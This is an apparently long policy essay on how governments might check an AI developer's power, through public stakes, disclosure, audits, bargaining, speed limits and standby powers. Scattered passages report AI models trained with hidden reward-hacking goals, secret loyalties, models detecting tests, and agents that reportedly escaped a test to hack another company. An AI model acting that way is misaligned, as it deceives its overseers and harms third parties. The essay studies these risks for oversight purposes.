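In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5% of the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and added that OpenAI hoped other AI companies would give similar stakes. The shares might go into savings accounts for Americans or another vehicle. OpenAI has called publicly for a fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, but no published agreement sets out what rights the 5% would carry. According to The Next Web (2026), the open questions include whether the shares would come with voting rights, who would manage the fund and whether Congress would have to approve.

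The offer may also have lapsed. Cameron's blog post *Silicon Valley Socialism* (7 October 2026) cites a newspaper report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately rejected the plan. This evidence is second-hand, and President Trump was still telling *Time* magazine that he might take stakes in AI companies.

A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $50 billion for every $1 trillion of the company's value, or about $150 for each American. A fund that paid out a twentieth of that each year would give each person about $7. If the problem is relative decline, this would help a little, but it would become meaningful only if many companies joined in or their value grew enormously. If the problem is domination, the stake would do nothing unless the shares came with rights that nobody has yet described. Even full voting rights on 5% of the shares could not block anything the other shareholders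 wanted.

### Anthropic's pledge

According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on 18 October, the company would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve. The board could add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might give to charities or pay particular groups directly, such as workers who have lost out to AI. Anthropic rules out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

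The public gets neither income rights nor control rights under these terms. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic would decide who received money. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, generally stops a company from voting its own shares, so the 5% would probably not give anyone a vote. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reported that Anthropic would publish details of the fund's governance in the following months, and that Elon Musk, who runs a rival, recommended giving the shares directly to the public. That would give people income rights, but their votes would be spread too thinly among millions to matter.

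If the correct diagnosis is relative decline, the fund would be a large and welcome charity. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gave before the share sale, 5% would be worth $75 billion. If the correct diagnosis is domination, the fund would resemble the kindly master's generosity. A town whose mayor had criticised the company could not sue for a grant it didn't get, and charities that hoped for money would have a reason to keep quiet, even if Anthropic never intended to punish critics. The company could still add an independent board of trustees with published criteria and a duty to hear appeals, which would remove much of the problem.

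### Sanders's 50%

Senator Bernie Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would give the public by far the most control. Companies with more than $200 million in yearly sales from AI would issue new shares to a federal fund until the fund held half of every class of their stock. A seven-member commission within the Treasury would cast all the fund's votes and put as many of its own representatives as possible on the companies' boards. Their task would be to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial soundness, even at the expense of profit.

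The bill also has safeguards against capture. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party. Commissioners could not hold shares in AI companies or work for one within five years of leaving, and they would have to publish their votes at least quarterly. A five-year ban like this would have stopped the regulator in the example from taking a job with the company soon after ruling in its favour.

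A shareholder with half of the votes can block a decision that needs a majority, but cannot pass one that everybody else opposes. At Anthropic, if the fund's new shares carried the same rights as the existing ones, the fund would hold half of the class that chooses most of the board, and the fund and the trust could each prevent the other from appointing anyone.

The income rights are weaker than the publicity suggests. Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% yearly dividend could pay every American over $1,000. But under the bill, Congress would have to approve the money each year and could spend it on health care, housing or education instead. Citizens' claim to the dividend would be no more enforceable than Alaskans' was in 2016.

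It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Cameron argues that a government can use its shares to control companies or sell them to raise money, but can't keep doing both, since technology companies pay small dividends. The bill bars any payment that would require the fund to sell shares. To pay the fund $350 billion in dividends (5% of $7 trillion), the companies would have to pay the same amount to the holders of the other half of their shares, for a total of $700 billion a year. They would otherwise have spent much of that money on chips and research.

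The bill would also break up companies by separating AI from every other business within 90 days of becoming law. Google would have to separate its AI work from its search advertising. But the bill counts models, chips, data centres and robots as AI, so the new company could keep them together. A developer that worked only on AI would not have to split at all, even if it ran the country's tax office.

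If the country is only in relative decline, the bill would be an expensive mistake. Existing owners would keep their shares, but issuing new shares to the fund would halve their portion of each company. Investors might put less into the next generation of models, and officials would gain votes in companies that courts and competitors already kept in check. Under emerging domination, those votes and the board seats would check the companies' power, provided the commissioners were not afraid of the companies. The votes and seats would also give the state more power. Someone a company had wronged would still have to persuade the commission to act, since the bill gives individuals no new right to challenge the company. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

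| Proposal | Income rights for the public | Control rights for the public | If people are only falling behind | If domination is emerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reported 5% | Possible, but not agreed | Not agreed, and small at best | A small gain | No check on the company |
| Anthropic's 5% | None that anyone could enforce | None | A large charity | Recipients depend on the company's choices |
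| Sanders's 50% | Whatever Congress approves each year | Half the votes, through a commission | Larger payments, at a high cost to investment | A strong check, if the commission stays independent |

### When the regulator owns shares

Public shareholding could make it harder to restrain a company later. Axios pointed out that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have an interest of its own when deciding whether to limit a model's release. Zuckerman (2026) suspects in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that a fund may simply protect AI companies from regulation and competition.

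A government's conflict of interest grows with its stake in the company. If a safety rule took a fifth off the value of a $1 trillion company, a government with 5% of the shares would lose $10 billion, and one with 50% would lose $100 billion. The 5% stake would probably be tolerable in a country with working courts, since rivals and injured customers could still sue the company. But if officials already feared the developer, the stake would give them another reason not to regulate it.

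Yearly payments would extend the conflict to voters. Alaskan politicians who want to cut the dividend face angry constituents, and members of Congress who wanted to restrict an AI company would too, because the restriction would shrink the fund that paid for everyone's cheque.

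## Which remedies help under either diagnosis?

A tax, a break-up or a public shareholding can do harm, or nothing useful, if ministers have made the wrong diagnosis. Disclosure rules, audits and whistleblower protection looked better in the invented loss table. Adding them to cash transfers raised the loss by 3 units under relative decline and lowered it by 35 under domination. They are therefore a candidate for a *robust remedy*, one whose result is acceptable under both diagnoses, though it may be the best under neither. Whether real measures are robust depends on how they have worked elsewhere and how easily a company could get round them.

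### Hadshar's case for public knowledge

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar says a small group might seize institutions, grow rich enough to bypass them, or leave everyone else unable to understand what is going on. She is unsure which route matters most, so she would prioritise measures that help against several of them, and she thinks better public knowledge is one such measure. Reporters who can find out what an AI company is doing might expose a planned coup, a corrupt contract or a biased AI adviser. In a summary of the interview, its host, Qureshi, calls such measures the most robust and describes defences against power grabs as helpful but narrower.

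Hadshar also argues that a power grab might come at the end of a long, messy process and involve an organisation that does not exist yet. Defences designed for today's government could then protect the wrong institution.

She compares several ways power might become concentrated, but she does not consider the downsides of the measures if it were not becoming concentrated at all. Ministers need to know those too. They also need measures that the company cannot easily evade and that still work when officials fear it.

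| Measure | Cost if people are only falling behind | Value once officials fear the company | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of capabilities and government contracts | Low, if it leaves out current prices and security details | Some, if people beyond the company's reach can use it | Claim secrecy |
| Whistleblower protection | Low | Some, if insiders can report to several bodies | Dismiss people on other grounds |
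| Independent audits | Moderate | Depends on who appoints and pays the auditor | Choose the auditor and limit access |
| Strong AI for legislatures, courts and journalists | Low | Little, if the company supplies it | Supply it, or withhold the best version |
| Bargaining over data and labour | Moderate | High while the company needs what people supply | Do without them |

### Disclosing capabilities and contracts

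A disclosure law could require an AI company to report what its strongest models can do, including models it uses only internally, and require ministries to publish their contracts with the company. The most revealing terms would be those covering how a ministry can leave the contract and who else could run the service.

Studies of ordinary government purchasing are encouraging. In *Lights on the Shadows of Public Procurement*, Monika Bauhr and colleagues (2020) examined 3.5 million contracts that European authorities awarded between 2006 and 2015. When authorities released more information about a tender, they were less likely to receive only one bid, which is a common warning sign of corruption. Most of the benefit came from information released before the award, when rival bidders could still object.

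In the country with dependent officials, few rivals are left to object. Foreign reporters and opposition politicians could still read a published contract and learn that the tax office has no other supplier, which is useful if they can act on it.

Disclosure can also harm a healthy market. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual concrete makers charged, hoping that buyers would shop around. Svend Albæk and colleagues (1997) found that prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year, probably because each company could now see its rivals' discounts. AI contracts should therefore be published without current prices. Reports on capabilities should also omit details that would help a hacker.

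The obvious way around such a law is to call a contract a matter of national security. A company might also supply the ministry through a subcontractor that the law doesn't cover. An independent body that could inspect secret contracts would close part of the gap.

### What employees reveal

Outsiders often learn from employees what a company most wants to hide. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, industry regulators and the media 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, only 7%.

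Financial rewards make a difference to whether employees report fraud. American law lets people who report fraud against the government claim a share of what it recovers, which is especially useful in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the health-care frauds in the study, compared with 14% in other industries.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found an even larger role for insiders in its 2024 survey of 1,921 cases, most of them much smaller. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. External auditors uncovered 3%.

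These figures cover only detected frauds. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated, in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), that about two-thirds of corporate frauds go undetected. They based this on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, which forced its clients to hire new auditors with strong incentives to look for fraud.

Domination may be harder to report than fraud, which is illegal and usually leaves false records. An employee who knows that regulators hope for jobs at the company, or that the tax office can no longer do without it, may have no offence to report. Whistleblower protection would have to cover information about such dependence as well as crimes, and let people take it to parliament or a court if the regulator is afraid of the company.

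In the country with working courts, these rules would do little harm beyond some false accusations and leaked secrets. But companies can evade them by giving another reason for a dismissal. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI is right about the dismissals, that fear would make its remaining staff less useful as a check on the company.

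Automation will also leave fewer people to report problems. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that replacing officials with AI could make a government less transparent if the AI systems have no good way to raise an alarm.

### Audits and who appoints the auditor

Auditors can look for problems that no employee has noticed or dares to mention. *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) describes Benjamin Olken's experiment with audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. The government told some villages that it would definitely audit them, when the usual chance was about 4%. In those villages, the share of spending that engineers could not account for fell by about eight percentage points. Encouraging villagers to monitor the work themselves had little effect on average.

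An auditor who depends on the audited company is much less useful. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment with 473 of these plants. Under the usual system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were above it. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had complied, and the plants went on to pollute less.

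AI auditors face an additional problem, because the head of a company might train its models to serve him while they appear to serve their users. 80,000 Hours calls this a secret loyalty and warns that each generation of models could pass it on to the next. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could find something similar. The researchers trained a model with a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the software that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed.

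The experiment involved one model and a goal that the researchers had planted, so it provides little evidence about how auditors would fare against a company working hard to deceive them. It does suggest that access matters a great deal. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, makes the same case from experience in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that examining only the finished model misses problems that arise during training or internal use, and that a model may notice it is being tested. Apollo earns its income from such work, but Marks and colleagues' result supports its argument.

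Even with good access, evaluators can learn only so much from tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to infer much from test results about a model's behaviour in other settings.

In the country with working courts, the main drawbacks would be fees, delays to new products and a few more people having access to valuable secrets. The fees would burden small developers most, so a sensible law would exempt them. Hadshar also fears that checks for secret loyalties could merely help a different actor seize power.

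### Better tools for the people who check power

A parliamentary committee may receive a damning audit and not understand it. Hadshar wants legislatures, courts and investigative reporters to have the best AI systems, so that governments and companies are not the only ones with them. A committee could use these systems to check a ministry's claim that no other supplier could run the tax office, and a reporter could use them to search thousands of contracts for the names of former officials.

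The evidence that such people are worth equipping is better than the evidence that AI would help them. In *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (2022), Jonas Heese and colleagues found that after an American local newspaper closed, companies' nearby facilities committed 1.1% more violations and paid 15% more in penalties. Reporters seem to deter misconduct, but the study doesn't show that AI tools would make them better at it. AI tools can also introduce errors, as when American lawyers filed briefs citing cases that a chatbot had invented.

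These tools would be useful and fairly cheap in either country, provided the company under scrutiny doesn't supply them. A judge who used the developer's model in a case against the developer would reveal his questions to one of the parties, and the answers might be biased. Courts and parliaments would be safer with two unrelated suppliers, or with a freely downloadable model on their own machines, even if it were somewhat weaker. Unless a law guaranteed these institutions access, the company could also withhold its strongest model for safety reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

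Hadshar favours a related rule that AI systems used by governments be trained to obey the law and refuse unlawful orders. This could partly replace the safeguard provided by soldiers and officials who might have refused such orders. The rule would give little protection if the dominating company did the training and nobody could check it.

### Bargaining over data and labour

Disclosure, audits and better tools all give people information. Collective bargaining gives them something to withhold. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users bargain as groups over the data that AI companies need. Their reasoning runs as follows:

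1. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero.
2. People who produce information can therefore earn a living from it only if something limits copying, such as copyright, secrecy or the difficulty of extracting what is valuable.
3. AI makes extraction much easier, so more of the value goes to whoever has the computing power and capital to exploit information at scale.
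4. Producers who bargain together could limit access and demand payment, reports on how a company uses their data, or restrictions on its products.

A trusted organisation would negotiate for each group. Governments would have to assure these groups that they aren't breaking competition law, since separate sellers who agree on terms look much like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues doubt that regulation alone would be enough, because AI companies have political influence and governments struggle to coordinate across borders. They also doubt that freely available models would be enough if the best private models stay ahead or if people need a lot of capital to profit from the free ones.

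If the problem is only relative decline, bargaining would move some income from developers to the people whose work they use. It would also raise costs for everyone who trains a model. A company with billions in revenue could afford a licence that a newcomer could not, so bargaining might leave fewer competitors.

If the problem is domination, the value of collective bargaining depends on how much the company needs the other side. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract under which studios cannot make them use AI and must tell them when material they receive is AI-generated. Canadian news publishers had less to withhold when Canada passed a law that year to make large platforms pay for news. Google agreed to contribute C$100 million a year, but Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there.

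AI companies would often be in Meta's position. They already have copies of much of the public internet, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right about automation, they will need fewer workers too. Bargaining would work best early, while companies still need new data and human labour. Groups could use that time to negotiate lasting rights, such as access to audits, as well as payments, which a company could later stop.

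### What is already law

By late 2026 American states had written parts of these measures into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, though they don't have to hire any. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

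The act also protects staff who work on safety risks. If such an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed them anyway.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law would do much to reveal domination. California's law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company that gained power over the tax office without hurting anyone would have nothing to report.

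An Illinois law on AI in employment, also in force since January 2026, is narrower but gives more power to the people affected. Employers must tell workers when they use AI to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss, and may not use it in ways that discriminate. A worker can complain to the state's human rights department and later sue, whereas in California the attorney general mainly decides whether to act against a developer.

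Older laws may matter more. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state alleges a public nuisance and violations of its Unfair Competition Law, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, counts 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found.

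The fines may be small. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation, or $200,000 if a court counts each of the 80 incidents once. A court might count many more violations. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state also wants the judge to make OpenAI change its practices and surrender profits. Bonta's complaint says OpenAI's lack of transparency has hidden the full extent of its violations, so the state has had to sue without knowing all the facts.

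### What companies have only promised

In late September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR reported that they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, so a company could fail to hire an auditor, and so break its pledge, without violating any law.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Anthropic has come closer to keeping that promise. Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can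 question in public.

Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need its approval to publish. Even METR cannot see customer data, so it might learn how Anthropic trained a model without learning how a ministry relies on it. Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and pays it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already have a joint business group. Choosing and paying its own evaluator resembles the arrangement in Gujarat before the experiment.

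On 16 November, OpenAI announced four AI research organisations as assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) pointed out that the assessors receive much less than Altman had promised in September. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not pre-approved. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

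The contracts are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team working for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and Apollo may explain publicly what it could not examine. But the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, and that nobody will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

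None of the four assessments is about the company's power over others. Apollo will look for models that secretly work against their developers' intentions. A model that secretly served OpenAI's own leadership would be carrying out those intentions, so Apollo might find it only by chance.

| Instrument | Who could enforce it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| California's AI safety law | The attorney general, and protected employees over retaliation |
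| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody until January 2027, then the state |
| Illinois's law on AI in employment | The state and affected workers |
| White House Accord | Nobody |
| Embedded evaluators | Only the parties to each contract |

Promises can sometimes matter in court. Bonta also argues that OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive. If he wins on that point, companies will know that breaking a public pledge can be an offence, though some may respond by making vaguer pledges.

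### The charge that these measures are safe because they are weak

A critic might say that audits and disclosure have so few drawbacks because they leave the company's power intact. In the country with dependent officials, an auditor could prove that the developer had held up a town's benefit payments, a newspaper could print the proof, and nothing might happen. 80,000 Hours concedes much of this in its guide, warning that powerful people might remove safeguards that became inconvenient and that even all the measures on its list might not solve the problem.

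Weak measures can still be worth having if they add little loss. In the loss table, the checks add 3 units under relative decline. If the probability of domination is 25%, they are worth adding to cash transfers as long as they remove more than 9 of the 90 units of harm that transfers leave. At 10%, they would have to remove more than 27, which is a lot to expect of a voluntary audit.

A weak check is worse than none if people trust it too much. Suppose the probability of domination is 25%, and an audit clears every harmless company but also 60% of dominating ones. A clean report should lower the probability only to about 17%. If ministers believe the audit misses just 10% of dominating companies, they will lower it to about 3% instead. Given the losses in the table, they would then drop the full package and send only cash. Apollo's right to say what it could not examine is therefore one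 of the more valuable terms in its contract.

The usual reply is that the measures reinforce one another, and some evidence supports this. In Brazil, audits hurt corrupt mayors because voters could remove them. The federal government chose municipalities by lottery, audited how they spent federal money and published the results. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that where auditors had reported two corrupt violations, publication before an election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about seven percentage points. Where a local radio station could spread the news, the chance fell by about 11 points.

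The German payments company Wirecard is a harder test, because its regulator took its side. A company lawyer in Singapore leaked documents, and from January 2019 the *Financial Times* published evidence of fraud. The regulator, BaFin, responded by temporarily banning bets against the company's shares and filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. Wirecard's auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. Then another firm carried out a special audit and could not verify much of the business. EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts, and Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 with €1.9 billion missing.

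Wirecard's insiders, reporters and second auditor succeeded together, though each might have failed alone. But it took them about 17 months, and they had help that the country with dependent officials might lack. The newspaper was based abroad, and the company needed investors, who could sell their shares. A developer that collected the country's taxes would not have to worry about foreign reporters or investors selling.

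Adopting several measures together helps by making abuses more likely to be exposed. Suppose disclosure, whistleblowers and audits each have an independent 30% chance of exposing an abuse. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If courts and agencies act on 90% of exposed abuses, they would correct about 59% of all abuses, compared with 27% with only one of the measures.

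If frightened officials act on only 20% of the abuses exposed, the three measures together correct about 13% of all abuses. A fourth measure that exposed abuses equally well would raise that to 15%, while doubling the chance that officials act would instead raise it to 26%. The real figures would probably be lower, because fear would also silence employees and auditors. The package is therefore most useful if parliament adopts it while courts are still willing to rule against the company. After that, a court officer who can carry out an order without the company's software would do more good than another disclosure rule.

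## When does keeping options open beat acting at once?

Ministers who are unsure whether the developer dominates people could adopt the package of cash transfers, checks and a standby power this year and keep the option of a break-up for later. By then they may know more, but they may also no longer be able to act. The loss table leaves out both possibilities.

### What a reversible choice is worth

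Economists first worked out the value of keeping options open in decisions about land. A valley left wild this year can still be built on later, but building on it is irreversible. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that when one choice is irreversible and better information is coming, the reversible choice is worth more than its expected payoff suggests. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that might destroy public forests. Economists call this extra value *option value*, or *quasi-option value* to distinguish it from an older idea about risk aversion.

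Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with two periods. Let B₁(0) and B₁(1) be the first-period benefits of leaving the land alone and of building on it, and B₂(0) and B₂(1) the uncertain benefits in the second period. E stands for an expected value. A planner can expect one of three totals:

- Building now brings B₁(1) + E[B₂(1)].
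- Waiting without learning anything brings B₁(0) + max(E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]).
- Waiting and then learning the truth brings B₁(0) + E[max(B₂(0), B₂(1))].

Option value is the third total minus the second. It is never negative, because someone who chooses after seeing the outcome does at least as well on average as someone who chooses before.

The same reasoning applies to the developer. Suppose ministers put the probability of domination at 70%, can choose only the package or a break-up, and cannot reverse a break-up. Suppose also that each loss in the table falls evenly over two periods.

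1. Breaking up the company now has an expected loss of 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 20 = 23.
2. If ministers use the package first and learn nothing, their best plan is to break up the company in the second period. The expected loss is 13 + 11.5 = 24.5.
3. If they use the package first and then learn the true diagnosis, the second period costs only 0.3 × 2.5 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.75. The total is 20.75.

Ministers who ignored the coming information would order the break-up at once, although waiting is better by 2.25 units. The option value is 24.5 − 20.75 = 3.75. When full information is coming, the probability of domination needed to justify an immediate break-up rises from 62.5% to about 77%.

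This result holds most firmly for all-or-nothing choices. When planners can choose how much to build, the prospect of learning does not always favour caution. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, argues that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

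Ministers are unlikely to learn the truth by next year. Fisher points out that the right to postpone a decision and the information gained by waiting have value only together. If ministers will learn only whether the signal from the earlier example, a senior regulator's move to the company, has appeared, the second-period loss falls only from 11.5 to 10.6. The total loss from waiting is then 23.6, slightly more than from an immediate break-up. If the company can hide the signal half the time, the evidence has no value, because ministers would order the break-up in the second period whatever they saw.

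### When waiting is the irreversible choice

People who want the government to hold back often treat a remedy as permanent and inaction as temporary, and they have a point about remedies. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* observes that governments rarely repeal regulations, so a new rule is a kind of irreversible investment. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes that policy costs can be irreversible too, for example when a rule makes companies buy equipment with only one use.

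But reversibility comes in degrees. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online forum post, says reversibility depends on how far an effect would fade by itself and how far people could reverse it if they tried. The effects of the 1984 AT&T break-up faded a surprising amount. By the end of 2006, one of the seven regional companies had bought three of the others and AT&T itself.

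Domination may fade less easily. In the two-period example, suppose a dominating developer might entrench its position during the first period, so that the second period's loss is 50 units, as much as if ministers had done nothing. Waiting is then better only if the chance of entrenchment is below about 8%. If entrenchment would only make the break-up impossible and the package would keep working, waiting is better unless the chance is above about 43%. The case for delay therefore depends heavily on a risk that nobody can estimate well, as the evidence on countries that lost their democracy showed.

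AI makes this harder because regulators tend to act late. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, cite a survey of AI governance documents that found they focus mostly on the stages when people are already using a system. By then, they argue, the system's design choices have had widespread effects that laws struggle to undo. A ministry that has built all its procedures around one supplier's software faces this problem even if the supplier has done nothing wrong.

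### Speed limits

Governments can also let a technology grow at a controlled pace so that they learn more before the next step. Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, have worked out what this policy should look like when the company knows more than the regulator.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, imagine a firm developing a technology that is either beneficial or harmful. The firm learns which as it goes along, but the regulator cannot see what it has learned. Nobody can undo the development, because people will still know how to build the technology. At any level of confidence that the technology is beneficial, the firm wants to develop it further than the regulator does, perhaps because the firm keeps more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

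The danger is "weak optimism", in which the firm is just confident enough to continue and the regulator, with the same information, would stop. In an invented example, the firm gains 1 from each unit of development if the technology is beneficial and loses 1 if it is harmful. Society has the same gains and losses, but loses a further 0.01 times the square of the number of units if the technology is harmful. A firm that is 51% confident the technology is beneficial expects a small gain from every further unit, so it never stops. At 100 units, it expects a total gain of 2, while society expects a loss of 47.

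A firm can become weakly optimistic simply because each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer. In the worst case that Koh and Sanguanmoo identify, bad news arrives just often enough that its absence keeps the firm willing to continue.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a single up-front fee followed by a hard limit on development, with no further tax before the limit. A tax on every step could make the firm stop for the wrong reason. Without one, the firm stops early only if it has become pessimistic, and because it was already keener than the regulator, the regulator would want to stop too. The hard limit protects society from a firm that would continue on weak optimism. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare the policy to "regulatory sandboxes", in which companies test new financial products under supervision. Regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions had set these up by 2020. If the regulator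 is learning too, it should raise or lower the limit as its beliefs change.

In that model, people learn only by developing the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by waiting, since some side effects appear only with time. The best policy then becomes an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the technology may grow by each date. The regulator revises the cap as it learns. The firm pays nothing below the cap and faces a prohibitive penalty above it. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information.

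Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy is optimal in the worst case. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly how much risk it likes. For every possible policy, they ask how badly society could do across all those possibilities, and the speed limit has the best such minimum. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. If the firm knows no more than the regulator, no policy can do better than the regulator's own path.
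2. If the firm knows more, it may go slower than the cap, because it has had bad news or wants to wait for more.
3. Society is more cautious than the firm, so whatever persuades the firm to slow down is good enough reason for society too. Society does at least as well as in the first case.

The pessimism applies only to the firm. The regulator still starts with a probability that the technology is harmful, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such probabilities applies here too.

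Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only policy offering this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. This matters to a parliament that cannot bind its successors, because the next government would be tempted to change a ten-year cap as soon as it learned something new, and companies would plan for that.

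In the country with dependent officials, parliament could limit the share of the state's work that runs on the developer's systems. It might let the developer take over one large agency a year, and only after the previous agency had shown that it could switch to another supplier. Officials would learn from each step, and no step would put the whole state at risk.

The proofs do not fully carry over to domination. In the 2026 model, a harmful technology hurts the firm too, though less than it hurts society, which is why the firm's caution is good for society. A developer that gained from officials' dependence would not slow down on learning that dependence was growing. It might even hold back when the technology would benefit the public and go as far as the cap allows when it would harm them, which could leave society worse off than under the regulator's own path.

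The models also assume that the regulator can see how far the firm has gone and punish it for exceeding the cap. If a company would earn $500 million by doing so and the fine is $1 billion, a 20% chance of paying it won't deter the company. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic debate to decide who should set the limits and how to monitor and enforce them. In the country with dependent officials, the developer could exceed the cap without any agency acting.

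### Powers held in reserve

Governments have several ways to postpone a drastic remedy without giving it up. The most direct is a standby power, which needs rules on what event triggers it, who decides that the event has happened, and what follows.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act has an unusually clear trigger. If the European Commission finds that one of the large platforms covered by the law has broken its rules three times in eight years, it may open an investigation that can end in the forced sale of part of the business. But a company can spend years contesting each finding. American banking law relies on judgement instead. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve can make a large bank sell assets if the bank poses a "grave threat" to financial stability and two-thirds of a council of regulators agree. Regulators did not use this power in its first fifteen years,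 perhaps because no bank posed such a threat or because no regulator dared to say that one did.

A trigger for AI companies would work better if outsiders could check it. A trigger such as "undue influence over officials" would leave the decision to the officials being influenced. A reporter or an opposition politician can point to an unenforced court order, an unpaid tax bill or a ministry with only one possible supplier.

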